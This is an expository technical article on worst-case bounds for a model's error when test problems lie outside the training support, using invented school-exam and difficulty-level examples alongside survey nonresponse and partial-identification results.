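# Worst-case risk bounds that count test problems outside the training support as errors

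## Easy training problems, hard test problems and the part with no labels

In machine learning, easy-to-hard generalisation means how well a model performs on hard problems after training on easier ones. Researchers are interested in it because people can reliably mark answers to easy problems but often cannot do so for hard ones, so the problems that can train a model differ from those it will later meet. A risk bound is an upper limit on the model's error rate in that later use, valid under stated assumptions. One family of these bounds makes the worst-case assumption about problems that the training data could never have contained, which is that the model gets every one of them wrong. The bound therefore rises with the share of such problems. If they make up a third of the problems the model meets in use, the bound is at least a third, however well the model did in training.

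### Why train on problems that people can mark

A teacher with an answer key can mark a page of linear equations in a minute, but marking a long proof takes more skill. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics and generative AI, argues that without an easy way to check the work, a marker needs roughly the skill of someone who could have solved the problem, and often more, because spotting a believable mistake is harder than not making it. It cites earlier research in which undergraduates had to decide whether a purported proof proved its theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes judged by format and symbols instead of logic.

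Some hard problems are easy to check, though. A pupil may need an hour to find the roots of a cubic equation but only ten seconds to check them by substitution. The hard problems that cause trouble for training are proofs, modelling choices and research questions, which have no quick check.

Even experts with ample time make many mistakes on hard problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports estimated expert accuracies of 89.8 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at most 72 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Hard problems also cost more to label. These are the reasons for training on problems people can label and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones.

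A typical experiment uses MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. For example, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) supplies full solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The numbers of problems in the five levels are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so a little over half the problems count as hard. Answers to the hard problems exist, and an experimenter can use them to grade the model afterwards. A real user would not have these answers, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out about their own test set in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Hase and colleagues note the same limit on their results, because they could measure only on datasets that humans had already labelled reliably, which leaves out unsolved scientific questions.

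Current interest in the problem comes largely from plans to hand research over to AI systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Human approval is a poor training signal for such tasks because it does not indicate correctness. One of the two alternatives they consider is to train on an easier proxy and trust generalisation, but they object that nobody can measure generalisation directly without a way to grade the true task. A risk bound is meant to give an upper limit on the error on the true task without grading it.

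"Easy" here means easy for people to mark, which is a poor guide to which problems are easy for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of test questions from the answers of thousands of language models and compared it with human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and at −0.08 on MATH. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) contains the same warning about chess puzzles, whose ratings reflect difficulty for human players.

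### The terms, on one school example

Suppose a school wants a model to answer its final exam. Teachers have marked the model's answers to many worksheet questions. Nobody has marked its answers to the exam, but the teachers know what kinds of questions the exam contains. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of problem | Share of worksheets | Share of exam | Density ratio *w* | Model's error rate |
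|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 60% | 12% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Quadratics that factor | 38% | 38% | 1 | 5% |
| Quadratics that need the formula | 2% | 20% | 10 | 30% |
| Proofs by induction | 0% | 30% | infinite | unknown |

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single answer is. If each question is worth ten marks, the loss can be the number of marks deducted, and the largest possible loss, *M*, is 10. The simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so *M* is 1.

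The *risk* is the expected loss of a fixed model on a given mix of problems. With zero-one loss it is the error rate. On the worksheets the model's risk is 0.60 × 1% + 0.38 × 5% + 0.02 × 30%, or 3.1 percent.

The *source distribution* is the mix of easy, reliably labelled problems used for training, here the worksheets. The *target distribution* is the mix of harder problems the model will be used on, here the exam. Each is a list of probabilities, and a handful of worksheets is only a sample from the source distribution.

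The *support* of a distribution is the set of problems to which it gives positive probability. Formula quadratics are in the support of the worksheets, even though they are only 2 percent of the problems, but induction proofs are not.

The *uncovered mass*, *u*, is the share of the target distribution that lies outside the support of the source distribution. Induction proofs make up 30 percent of the exam and none of the worksheets, so *u* is 0.30. Coverage is separate from difficulty. A formula quadratic is covered even if it is hard for this model, and a trivial question about reading a clock would be uncovered if no worksheet could contain one.

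*Covariate shift* means that the mix of problems changes between training and test, but the correct answer to each problem does not. For example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the roots 2 and 3 on both the worksheet and the exam, even if it appears more often on one than the other.

The *density ratio*, *w*, is a problem's probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. A formula quadratic is ten times as likely on the exam, so its *w* is 10. An induction proof has zero probability under the source, so its *w* is infinite.

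The density ratio *w* lets us estimate exam error from worksheet marks. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) describes the standard method, which is to multiply each source loss by its *w* and take the average. Under covariate shift, and if the source gives every target problem at least some minimum probability, this average converges on the target risk as the labelled sample grows. In the school example, the weights turn the 3.1 percent worksheet error into 0.12 + 1.9 + 6.0, or about 8 percentage points of exam error from the covered kinds of problem. Those kinds make up 70 percent of the exam, so the model gets 11.5 percent of those problems wrong. This is almost four times its worksheet error rate because the exam has more of the kinds it is bad at. Its error rate on each kind is the same in both.

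The remaining 30 percent of the exam has no marks to reweight. The model might prove all of those problems correctly or none of them, so its exam error could be anywhere from 8 to 38 percent. The worst-case bounds report the upper end. Reporting the whole range that the data and the stated assumptions allow, instead of a single estimate, is called *partial identification*.

What can we guarantee about the model's error rate on all target problems if we have labels only for the covered ones?

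### Rare problems and absent problems

The problems in the last two rows of the table need different remedies, though they look alike to a casual reader because the worksheets contain hardly any of one kind and none of the other.

Formula quadratics are rare, making up only about 20 of every 1,000 marked worksheet questions. If the model gets 6 of those 20 wrong, its estimated error rate on them is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 54 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but marking more questions improves it. A set of 100,000 worksheet questions would include about 2,000 formula quadratics, and the interval would shrink to about 28 to 32 percent. Neither set would include any induction proofs, so marking more worksheet questions would not help estimate the error rate on those.

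The *effective sample size* is the number of problems drawn directly from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this formula, 1,000 worksheet questions give about as precise an estimate as 200 questions from the covered part of the exam. As a kind of problem gets rarer in the source, its weight grows and the effective sample size falls. If its probability in the source is zero, the method fails. *KMM-CP* (2026), which describes a procedure for error guarantees under covariate shift, reports that forcing the source to match a poorly supported target requires extreme weights and sharply reduces the effective sample size. The procedure therefore corrects only within the region that source and target share.

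Epidemiologists encountered the same distinction earlier when studying *positivity*, the requirement that every kind of person in a study population has some chance of receiving each treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate deterministic violations, where some people could never have had the treatment, from stochastic ones, where some could have had it but by chance none in the sample did. Their example of a deterministic violation is estimating the effect of pregnancy on heart disease across everyone in the United States, including people who cannot become pregnant. They class deterministic violations as a problem of identifiability, because no amount of data can determine the answer, and stochastic violations as a problem of estimability, which a larger sample can help with. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*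 (2025) makes much the same distinction between structural and practical violations, and adds near violations, where the probability is positive but very small.

A sample alone may not reveal whether a kind of case is impossible or missing by chance. Zivich and colleagues give a table of invented patients in which one group has 15 treated members and no untreated ones. The table could have come from a population where everyone in that group is treated, or from one where 1 percent go untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would include no untreated member about 86 percent of the time. Telling these populations apart requires background knowledge. A developer who scrapes worksheets from the web may not have that knowledge, but one who writes the program that generates the easy problems does. If the program can produce only quadratics with whole-number roots, the developer knows that it will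 never produce any others.

Zivich and colleagues list a few options for when part of the target population has no data. One is to restrict the target population to the part with data, which for the school means letting the model answer only the covered questions. Others are to estimate a different quantity or to report bounds instead of a single estimate. It is also possible to assume a model that extrapolates, for instance one where the error rate changes smoothly with difficulty, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that assumption.

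Some guarantees assume that the training support contains every test problem. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study labelled source problems and unlabelled target queries, like the school's marked worksheets and unmarked exam. They ask when an operator can promise both to answer some minimum share of the target queries and to keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. Their theory requires that no query be more than *B* times likelier under the target than under the source, for some finite *B*, so every target problem lies inside the source support. Rare problems can still be difficult, however. Liu and colleagues prove that if an operator knows only this cap on the density ratios, no amount of data suffices in general, and some further structure is necessary. The school has such structure because its problems fall into four countable kinds.

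Having no labels for some problems is worse than having noisy ones, because two models can agree on every labelled problem and disagree on all the rest. Suppose every worksheet problem containing the word "more" calls for addition. One pupil reads the problems and another adds the numbers on seeing the word, and both get full marks. Then the exam includes a new type of problem: Anna has 5 apples, which is 3 more than Ben; how many has Ben? The first pupil answers 2 and the second 8. In a geometric version by Johansson and colleagues, the source points fill two opposite quarters of a square and the target points fill the other two. A rule based on the horizontal coordinate and one based on the vertical both classify the source perfectly. On the target, one is always right and the other always wrong, and no number of labelled source points or unlabelled target points can show which is right.

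### The two premises

The setting takes two things for granted. The first is that the labels on the easy problems are correct.

This is nearly true of school mathematics, though someone has to find the exceptions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen established test sets to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. Of 300 problems from GSM8K, they threw out 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer key of one. Their introduction puts the share of errors in GSM8K at 5 percent, but these counts come to 9 percent. In one discarded problem, a farmer has ten cow stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next. The counts are a minimum, since the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key.

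The hard end looks much worse. FrontierMath is a set of research-style problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42 percent, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. An error rate of one wrong key in 300 for easy problems, compared with about two faulty problems in five for hard ones, is a fair argument for training on easy problems, even if the two reviews did not count errors in the same way.

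Small label errors can still grow in a bound because the density ratio multiplies them. If one worksheet key in 300 is wrong, and all the wrong keys are for formula quadratics, which have a density ratio of 10, the estimate of the exam error can be off by more than 3 percentage points.

The second premise is that the labelling rule stays the same, which is the covariate-shift assumption. This mostly holds in school mathematics, but the right answer to "solve x² + 1 = 0" is "no solution" in an early algebra course and ±i in a later one. The premise also requires every target problem to have a right answer. Canavan and colleagues doubt that all real hard questions have one, and they mixed school word problems with normative political claims to test how training methods handle questions without a right answer.

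Whether the rule stays fixed also depends on how one describes a problem. If the description of an apple problem keeps only the two numbers and the word "more", the answer to a problem with that description is always the sum on the worksheets but sometimes the difference on the exam. The rule from description to answer has changed, even though the full text of each problem still fixes its answer. Johansson and colleagues prove that covariate shift can hold for the full problem and fail for a summary of it, and that only a summary that loses no information is safe for every pair of distributions.

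A finer description makes the second premise safer but reduces coverage. Johansson and colleagues note that overlap between source and target becomes less likely as the number of recorded features grows. If the description is the exact wording, almost any new problem is absent from the worksheets and *u* is close to 1. In MATH, if the description includes difficulty level, training on levels 1 to 3 leaves about 55 percent of the collection uncovered. If the description is subject alone, *u* is zero as long as every subject occurs somewhere in the easy levels. The model's answers are the same either way, but the second description requires the doubtful assumption that the model's error rate on easy algebra carries over to hard algebra.

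## Deriving the bound and why it cannot be tightened without assumptions

Once we choose how to describe a problem, *u* is a fixed number, and the bound follows in a few lines of arithmetic. Economists worked out this arithmetic for surveys in which some people never answer.

### Missing answers in a survey

In 1979 the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth drew a random sample of 6,812 young people living in the United States for yearly interviews. It had the 1991 employment status of 5,556 of them, 78.0 percent of whom had a job. The other 1,256, or 18.4 percent of the sample, had never been interviewed, had dropped out or had skipped the question. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, asked what these figures show about the whole population.

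They began with the law of total probability, by which an overall average is the average of each group multiplied by the group's share, added up:

share employed = 0.780 × 0.816 + (share employed among the missing) × 0.184

The only unknown is the employment rate among the missing people, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of them had a job, 63.6 percent of the population did. If all of them had one, 82 percent did. The interval is 18.4 points wide, the same as the missing share, and it holds whatever the reason people are missing.

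The economist Charles Manski had been developing this approach since 1989. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general rule for any quantity with a lowest and a highest possible value. Filling in every missing case with the lowest value gives one end of the interval, and filling in the highest gives the other. The rule needs both limits, because if outcomes had no upper limit, a few missing cases could make the average arbitrarily large. A bound on a model's risk therefore needs a largest loss, *M*. Zero-one loss has a maximum of 1 by definition, but a loss measured in money might have no maximum.

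### From survey answers to test problems

The survey argument also applies to target problems, with loss in place of employment and problems outside the source support in place of missing people. The survey respondents came from the population of interest, but the labelled problems come from the source distribution, so their losses need reweighting first.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of problem *x* under the source, *q*(*x*) its probability under the target, and *L*(*x*) the model's loss on it, which lies between 0 and *M*.

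1. The target risk is the sum of *q*(*x*) × *L*(*x*) over all problems.
2. Split that sum in two, with the problems where *p*(*x*) is positive in one part and the problems where *p*(*x*) is zero in the other.
3. In the covered part, multiply and divide each term by *p*(*x*). Since *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is the density ratio *w*, the sum becomes the source average of *w* × loss, written E_source[*w* × loss]. Covariate shift does its work here, because it makes the loss on a problem the same in both places.
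4. In the uncovered part, nobody has any labels. Each loss is between 0 and *M*, and the probabilities add up to *u*, so this part is between 0 and *u* × *M*.

Putting the parts back together gives

E_source[*w* × loss] ≤ target risk ≤ E_source[*w* × loss] + *u* × *M*

The term *u* × *M* is the full-loss charge.

The most similar published derivation comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new decision rule would do from records of an old one. For example, a company might want to predict how a new recommendation rule would perform using only logs from its current rule. If the current rule never shows some product to some customers, the logs contain no outcomes for those pairs. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the new rule's value into the part with records and the part without. They reweight the first part and fill in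 the lowest or highest possible outcome for the second. They call the resulting bounds an analogue of Manski's, and narrow them by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly.

Step 3 assumes that every problem in the source can get a label. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) handles the case where some source problems have no label by giving each labelled problem a second weight, one divided by its chance of being labelled. If teachers mark a random half of the quadratics, each marked one counts double. The method requires that every kind of problem have some chance of being labelled, and that the choice of which to label be as good as random among problems with the same description. So if teachers never mark some kind of worksheet problem, that kind belongs in *u*, even if it is common on the worksheets.

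### Six levels of difficulty

The next example, again with invented numbers, has six levels of difficulty. The source hardly touches level 5 and never reaches level 6.

| Level | Source share | Target share | Density ratio *w* | Model's error rate | Contribution to target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
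| 4 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.20 | infinite | unknown | 0 to 0.20 |

The model's error rate on the source is 4.3 percent. On the target, the covered levels (1 to 5) contribute 0.094 to the error rate and *u* is 0.20, so the error rate is between 0.094 and 0.294. The value of *u* is more than twice the covered levels' contribution. Even if further training reduced that contribution to zero, the upper bound would still be 0.20.

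A common shortcut is to assume that the missing cases are like the observed ones, which statisticians call *missing at random*. In the example, this gives level 6 the average error rate of the other five levels, 0.094/0.80, or 11.75 percent. That is almost certainly too low, because the model already misses 20 percent at level 5 and its error rate has risen with each level. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption has wide scientific support in perhaps one setting, the ideal randomised experiment, where chance alone decides which outcomes go unobserved. Here the level 6 problems lack labels because they are hard, not by chance.

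If a single number is needed, the midpoint of the interval is the safest choice because it has the smallest possible worst-case error, as Dominitz and Manski (2024) show for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. Here the midpoint, 0.194, is off by at most 0.10, while the missing-at-random figure of 0.1175 could be off by 0.177.

### Two answer keys that fit the same data

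No argument can narrow the interval without new assumptions, because the interval is *sharp*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, defines a sharp interval as one that contains only values that could have produced the same observed data. Her proof for missing outcomes sets all the missing cases to the lowest value, then all to the highest, and checks that both choices fit the data. The version for test problems uses two answer keys.

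Suppose the model is fixed and every level 6 problem has at least two conceivable answers. Two answer keys, A and B, agree on levels 1 to 5. On level 6, Key A always matches the model's answer and Key B always differs from it. The model's target error rate is 0.094 under Key A and 0.294 under Key B.

The most an evaluator could have is any number of labelled source problems, any number of unlabelled target problems, and the model's answers to all of them. None of the labelled problems is from level 6, so these data are the same whichever key is right. A method that turns them into an upper limit of 0.25 would therefore also give 0.25 under Key B, where the true error rate is 0.294, so the method is invalid. By the same reasoning, no valid method can give a lower limit above 0.094. A key that has the model right on half of level 6 makes the error rate 0.194, and other fractions give the other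 values between 0.094 and 0.294.

The same proof works for any loss as long as each uncovered problem has some possible key under which the model's loss is *M*. If the model can lose at most four marks out of ten on some problem, the bound should count four for that problem, not ten.

A mathematics problem has only one correct key, so Key B is often logically impossible. This doesn't help the evaluator, because ruling out Key B for a level 6 problem requires working out its answer, which gives the problem a label. Under the proof, the interval can still be narrowed by solving hard problems, but not by collecting statistics on easy ones.

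A bound can be valid without being sharp. Replacing every density ratio in the example with the largest one, 30, gives an upper limit of 30 × 0.043 + 0.20 = 1.49, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

An evaluator can sometimes rank two models with confidence while knowing little about how good either is. Suppose a second model has a covered part of 0.104, so its interval is 0.104 to 0.304. Subtracting the ends of the two models' intervals suggests that the second model could be anywhere from 19 points better to 21 points worse than the first. But if the two models give the same answer to 97 percent of the level 6 problems, any answer key marks those answers the same way. Their level 6 errors can then differ only on the remaining 3 percent, which is 0.6 percent of the target, so the second model is between 0.4 and 1.6 points worse, whatever the key. Manski warns in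 his 2003 book that subtracting the ends of two intervals usually gives a range wider than the data warrant.

Liu and colleagues use two indistinguishable worlds, which differ only on target problems outside the source support, to show how much uncovered mass *u* a system can tolerate if it may decline some queries. Here *β* is the smallest share of queries it must answer, and *α* is the highest error rate allowed among its answers. If the system makes no mistakes on covered problems, it can meet both limits only when *u* is at most 1 − (1 − *α*)*β*, regardless of the size of the training sample. If it must answer 90 percent of queries with at most 5 percent errors, *u* can be at most 14.5 percent. With *u* at 20 percent, the system would have to answer some level 6 problems to reach 90 percent, and if it got those wrong, about 11 percent of its answers would be wrong.

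### Why more easy data does not help

The width of the interval is *u* × *M*. Collecting a million more problems from levels 1 to 5 would make the risk estimate for the covered part more precise but leave the width at 0.20.

Dominitz and Manski show the same thing with a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, the best estimate is 50.1 percent, with a total error of up to 49.3 points. In their formula, the sampling part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of respondents, but the nonresponse part does not depend on *N*, so the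 maximum error would still be 49.3 points with unlimited respondents at that response rate.

A model trained on ten times as many easy worksheets may be better at level 6. But it is a different fixed model with its own interval, also 0.20 wide. The ends of that interval move only with the model's error on the covered part, so the improvement on level 6 changes neither of them.

A developer can narrow the interval by getting labels on problems that the source never produces. Molinari makes a similar point about surveys, where the remedy is a higher response rate instead of a larger sample. Suppose experts can label the easier half of level 6, and the model gets 30 percent of those problems wrong. These mistakes add 0.03 to the covered part, which raises the lower end of the interval, and *u* falls to 0.10. The interval becomes 0.124 to 0.224.

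### A model that guesses

The argument for counting every problem outside the training support as an error assumes that the model gives one fixed answer to each problem. Key B makes the correct answer differ from that answer every time. If the model picks its answer at random, no key can guarantee that the correct answer always differs from the model's.

Suppose each level 6 problem is multiple choice with *k* options, one of them correct, and the model chooses uniformly at random. Whichever option is correct, the model is right with probability 1/*k*, so level 6 contributes *u*(1 − 1/*k*) to the expected error. With four options this is 0.15 instead of 0.20, and the upper end of the interval falls from 0.294 to 0.244.

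No other way of randomising has a lower worst-case expected loss. If the model gives the options unequal probabilities, at least one option has a probability below 1/*k*, and an answer key that makes this option correct on every problem raises the expected loss above 1 − 1/*k*.

The drawback is that the lower end also rises to 0.244. A uniform guesser has the same expected error under every key, which removes the uncertainty but also any chance of doing well. Guessing beats the model's own answers only if the model would get fewer than a quarter of the level 6 problems right. Manski (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in medicine in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. When nobody knows which of two treatments is better, giving each treatment to some patients guarantees that some get the worse one, but avoids giving it to everybody.

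In practice, the reduction from random guessing is often tiny. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, *k* is 1,000 and the uncovered problems' contribution to the bound falls only from 0.200 to 0.1998. For a proof, there is no list of options to guess from. The ordinary randomness in a language model's output is not enough to get the full reduction. A model that gives one option 97 percent of the time and each of the other three 1 percent of the time has an expected loss of 0.99 in the worst case, when the correct answer is one of those three. The system also has to recognise which problems are uncovered, because guessing on levels 1 to 5 would throw away everything the model has learned.

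The discount also applies only to the expected error. On an exam with 200 uncovered four-option questions, a guesser would get 150 wrong on average, and usually between 138 and 162.

### Sampling error in both terms

So far the interval has used exact error rates and shares. A developer has to estimate them from samples, and the estimates are much less reliable for some levels than for others.

A set of 1,000 easy labels contains only about 10 problems from level 5, although level 5 makes up 30 percent of the target. Each of those 10 has a weight of 30, so each mistake among them adds 3 percentage points to the estimate of the covered part. A sample contains 2 such mistakes on average, but about one sample in seven has none, which makes the estimate about 0.034 instead of 0.094. The standard error of the estimate is 4.3 points, and level 5 accounts for 97 percent of the variance. By the effective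 sample size formula, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 67 problems drawn from the covered part of the target.

The uncovered mass is easier to estimate because it needs no labels. Someone sorts a sample of target problems into levels and counts those in level 6. With 1,000 target problems, the standard error is 1.3 points. This assumes the sorting is right, and a systematic sorting error would not shrink with a larger sample.

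Adding a limit for each term that fails at most 2.5 percent of the time gives an upper limit on the total that holds 95 percent of the time. The limit is 0.178 for the covered part and 0.225 for the uncovered mass, so the error rate is guaranteed to be at most about 40 percent, compared with 29.4 percent when everything is known exactly. This is optimistic, because the usual normal approximation works poorly with 10 observations. An exact binomial calculation for 2 mistakes in 10 gives an upper limit of 55.6 percent for the level 5 error rate, which raises the total to about 43 percent before allowing for error in levels 1 to 4.

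Horowitz and Manski found that sampling error was minor in their survey. The 95 percent limits for the lower end of their employment interval were 62.3 and 64.9 percent, a small range compared with the 18.4 points of uncertainty from missing answers. They expected sampling error to be minor in general, except when the sample is quite small or almost everyone responds. But their respondents were sampled directly from the population of interest, so every answer counted about equally. In the six-level example, the few labels with large weights determine the result, so 1,000 labels behave like a small sample. With 100,000 labels, sampling error is minor again, because the standard error of the covered part falls to 0.4 points while the interval is still 20 points wide.

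Sampling error also blurs the distinction between covered and uncovered problems. Suppose that one source problem in 1,000 comes from level 6. Then *u* is formally zero and, with unlimited labels, the interval shrinks to a single point. But 37 percent of samples of 1,000 contain no level 6 problem, and a developer with such a sample has the same evidence as if level 6 were uncovered. If the sample contains one level 6 problem and the model solves it, the exact upper limit on the level 6 error rate is still 97.5 percent. If the model solves ten out of ten, the limit is 31 percent. The bound should therefore count nearly all problems of a kind as errors when only one or two have labels, and that share should fall gradually as labels arrive.

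### The case for starting without assumptions

Many people will find an interval of 9.4 to 29.4 percent too wide to be useful. Cochran, one of the first statisticians to propose this kind of calculation, worked out with Mosteller and Tukey in 1954 how far nonresponse could have distorted the Kinsey survey of sexual behaviour. According to Manski's 2026 paper, Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

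Manski's reply rests on his law of decreasing credibility, which is that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Narrowing the interval for the model's error requires either labels or an assumption about level 6, and an interval narrowed by an assumption is only as believable as that assumption.

He also argues that people who disagree about how well models extrapolate can still all accept the assumption-free interval and use it as common ground for debating the rest. Molinari describes a procedure that follows from this, in which researchers start with what can be learned from the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the interval. In the example, a reader could then see that 9.4 points of the upper end come from measured mistakes and 20 from having no labels on level 6.

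The alternative is hard to check, because an assumption solely about the missing outcomes is non-refutable, meaning that no data of the kind already collected could contradict it (Manski 2003). A developer who claims that the model's error rate at level 6 is 25 percent can test the claim against any number of worksheets of that kind without finding a conflict. Manski lists "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to extrapolate, among the ways researchers overstate what they know, and he thinks that the rewards for strong and novel findings encourage it.

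Some would fill the gap by preferring the simplest explanation of the data, perhaps that a model that solves levels 1 to 5 has learned algebra and will keep using it. Manski rejects this as a general rule. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he sees no reason why choosing one of several hypotheses that fit should lead to good decisions. He also reports the opposing view, citing the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who writes that most thinkers see no reason to believe "the least we can get away with" when the evidence entitles them to more.

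The real disagreement is over how much the evidence justifies believing about level 6, and the law does not settle it. Manski concedes that the law gives no method for measuring credibility. It ranks assumptions by strength but does not determine whether a particular one is plausible enough to use. The interval for the model also depends on some assumptions. The survey version needs little beyond random sampling, while this one also needs covariate shift, correct labels on the easy problems and knowledge of which problems the source can never produce.

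Manski does not recommend stopping at the widest interval, and he sees a large middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number. The election poll shows how much a modest assumption can help. Other polling suggests that about two-thirds of voters identify with a party and split almost evenly. Dominitz and Manski take this as grounds for supposing that between 30 and 70 percent of nonrespondents prefer Trump, which reduces the total error from 49.3 points to 19.7. In general, the interval's width is the missing share multiplied by the range of values still possible for the missing cases. If a developer had good reason to believe that the model's error rate at level 6 was between 20 and 60 percent, the interval in the example would shrink from 20 points to 8, running from 0.134 to 0.214. That reason would need to come from something other than the easy labels.

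## Published bounds that contain a term for uncovered mass

Several published bounds for *domain adaptation*, which means training on one distribution and predicting on another, contain a term much like the full-loss charge, *u* × *M*. So does a result about logged decisions. These results differ in which problems count as uncovered. In the six-level example, where the source rarely produces level 5 and never produces level 6, that choice alone moves the upper bound for the same model from 0.294 to 0.643.

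### A threshold on source density

Johansson and colleagues count some rare problems as uncovered, along with the absent ones. They choose a small positive number *ε*, and a problem lacks sufficient support if its source density is below *ε* and no higher than its target density. When problems fall into separate kinds, such as the six levels, the density of a kind is its probability.

The proof splits the target risk at *ε*. A problem's probability is *p* under the source and *q* under the target.

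1. Where *p* is at least *ε*, they multiply each source loss by the density ratio *w*, as in the derivation of 0.294.
2. Where *p* is below *ε*, they write *q* as *p* plus a remainder, *q* − *p*. The first part is the source loss with a weight of 1.
3. They multiply the remainder by *M*, since no loss can be larger. Where *q* is smaller than *p* the remainder is negative, and they drop it, which can only raise the bound.

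The result, their Lemma 1, is

target risk ≤ E_source[*w*_ε × loss] + *M* × (excess target mass where *p* < *ε*)

where *w*_ε equals *w* above the threshold and 1 below it.

If *ε* is 0.01 or less in the six-level example, only level 6 lacks support and the bound is 0.294. If *ε* is 0.05, level 5 also falls below the threshold. The bound then uses level 5's measured error rate for only 0.01 of its target share, an amount equal to its source share, and counts the other 0.29 as errors. This raises the bound to 0.526. If *ε* is above 0.40, every level falls below the threshold and there is no reweighting. The bound is then the unweighted source error of 0.043 plus the 0.60 of target mass counted as errors, or 0.643.

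When the two distributions are known exactly, raising *ε* never tightens the bound, because it replaces measured losses with *M* or overcounts easy problems. Raising it is useful for reducing sampling error. Johansson and colleagues note that an *ε* close to zero allows very large weights, which make the estimate of the first term vary more from sample to sample. A larger *ε* makes this estimate steadier but loosens the bound.

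They prefer this bound to older ones, such as Ben-David's, that add a distance between the source and target distributions, because distance is a poor guide to coverage. In one of their examples, the source covers the whole target, and in another it misses a significant part. A common distance measure is smaller for the second pair. Their own measure, with *ε* at 0.2, is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

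An experiment with handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. The source contained all ten digits, and the target contained the same kind of images with some digits removed, so the source covered every target image. A network trained to make source and target images indistinguishable in its internal representation did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target, although ordinary training on the source should work well there.

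A density threshold gives results that depend on the unit of measurement, because density is probability per unit. A probability ratio does not have this defect. Suppose worksheet problems about trains involve distances spread evenly from 0 to 100 kilometres, and exam problems involve distances spread evenly from 0 to 50. In kilometres, the source density is 0.01 and the target density is 0.02. With *ε* at 0.001, the source supports every exam problem and the charge is zero. In metres, the densities are 0.00001 and 0.00002, both below *ε*, so the charge is half of *M* for the same problems and the same model.

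The same thing happens when someone makes a list of kinds finer. Suppose *ε* is 0.005 and a teacher splits level 4 into twenty topics of equal size. Each topic has a source share of 0.0045, which is below *ε*, so all of level 4 now lacks support and the bound rises from 0.294 to 0.393. The ratio *q*/*p* avoids both difficulties. It is 2 for the train problems in either unit, and 2.2 for each of the twenty topics, the same as for level 4.

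### Capping the density ratio

The same method of proof works with a limit on the ratio. Choose a number *B* of at least 1 and let each unit of source probability stand for at most *B* units of target probability. For every problem, split *q* into the part that the source can stand for, which is the smaller of *q* and *B* × *p*, and the excess. Reweight the first part and multiply the excess by *M*:

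target risk ≤ E_source[min(*w*, *B*) × loss] + *M* × (total excess of *q* over *B* × *p*)

When *B* is 5, the source share of level 5, which is 0.01, can represent 0.05 of the target. The bound counts the remaining 0.25 from level 5 and the 0.20 from level 6 as errors, for a total of 0.45. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the first term when a developer estimates it from 1,000 easy labels.

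| Cap *B* | Reweighted source error | Full-loss charge | Bound | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.094 | 0.20 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 0.454 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.004 |

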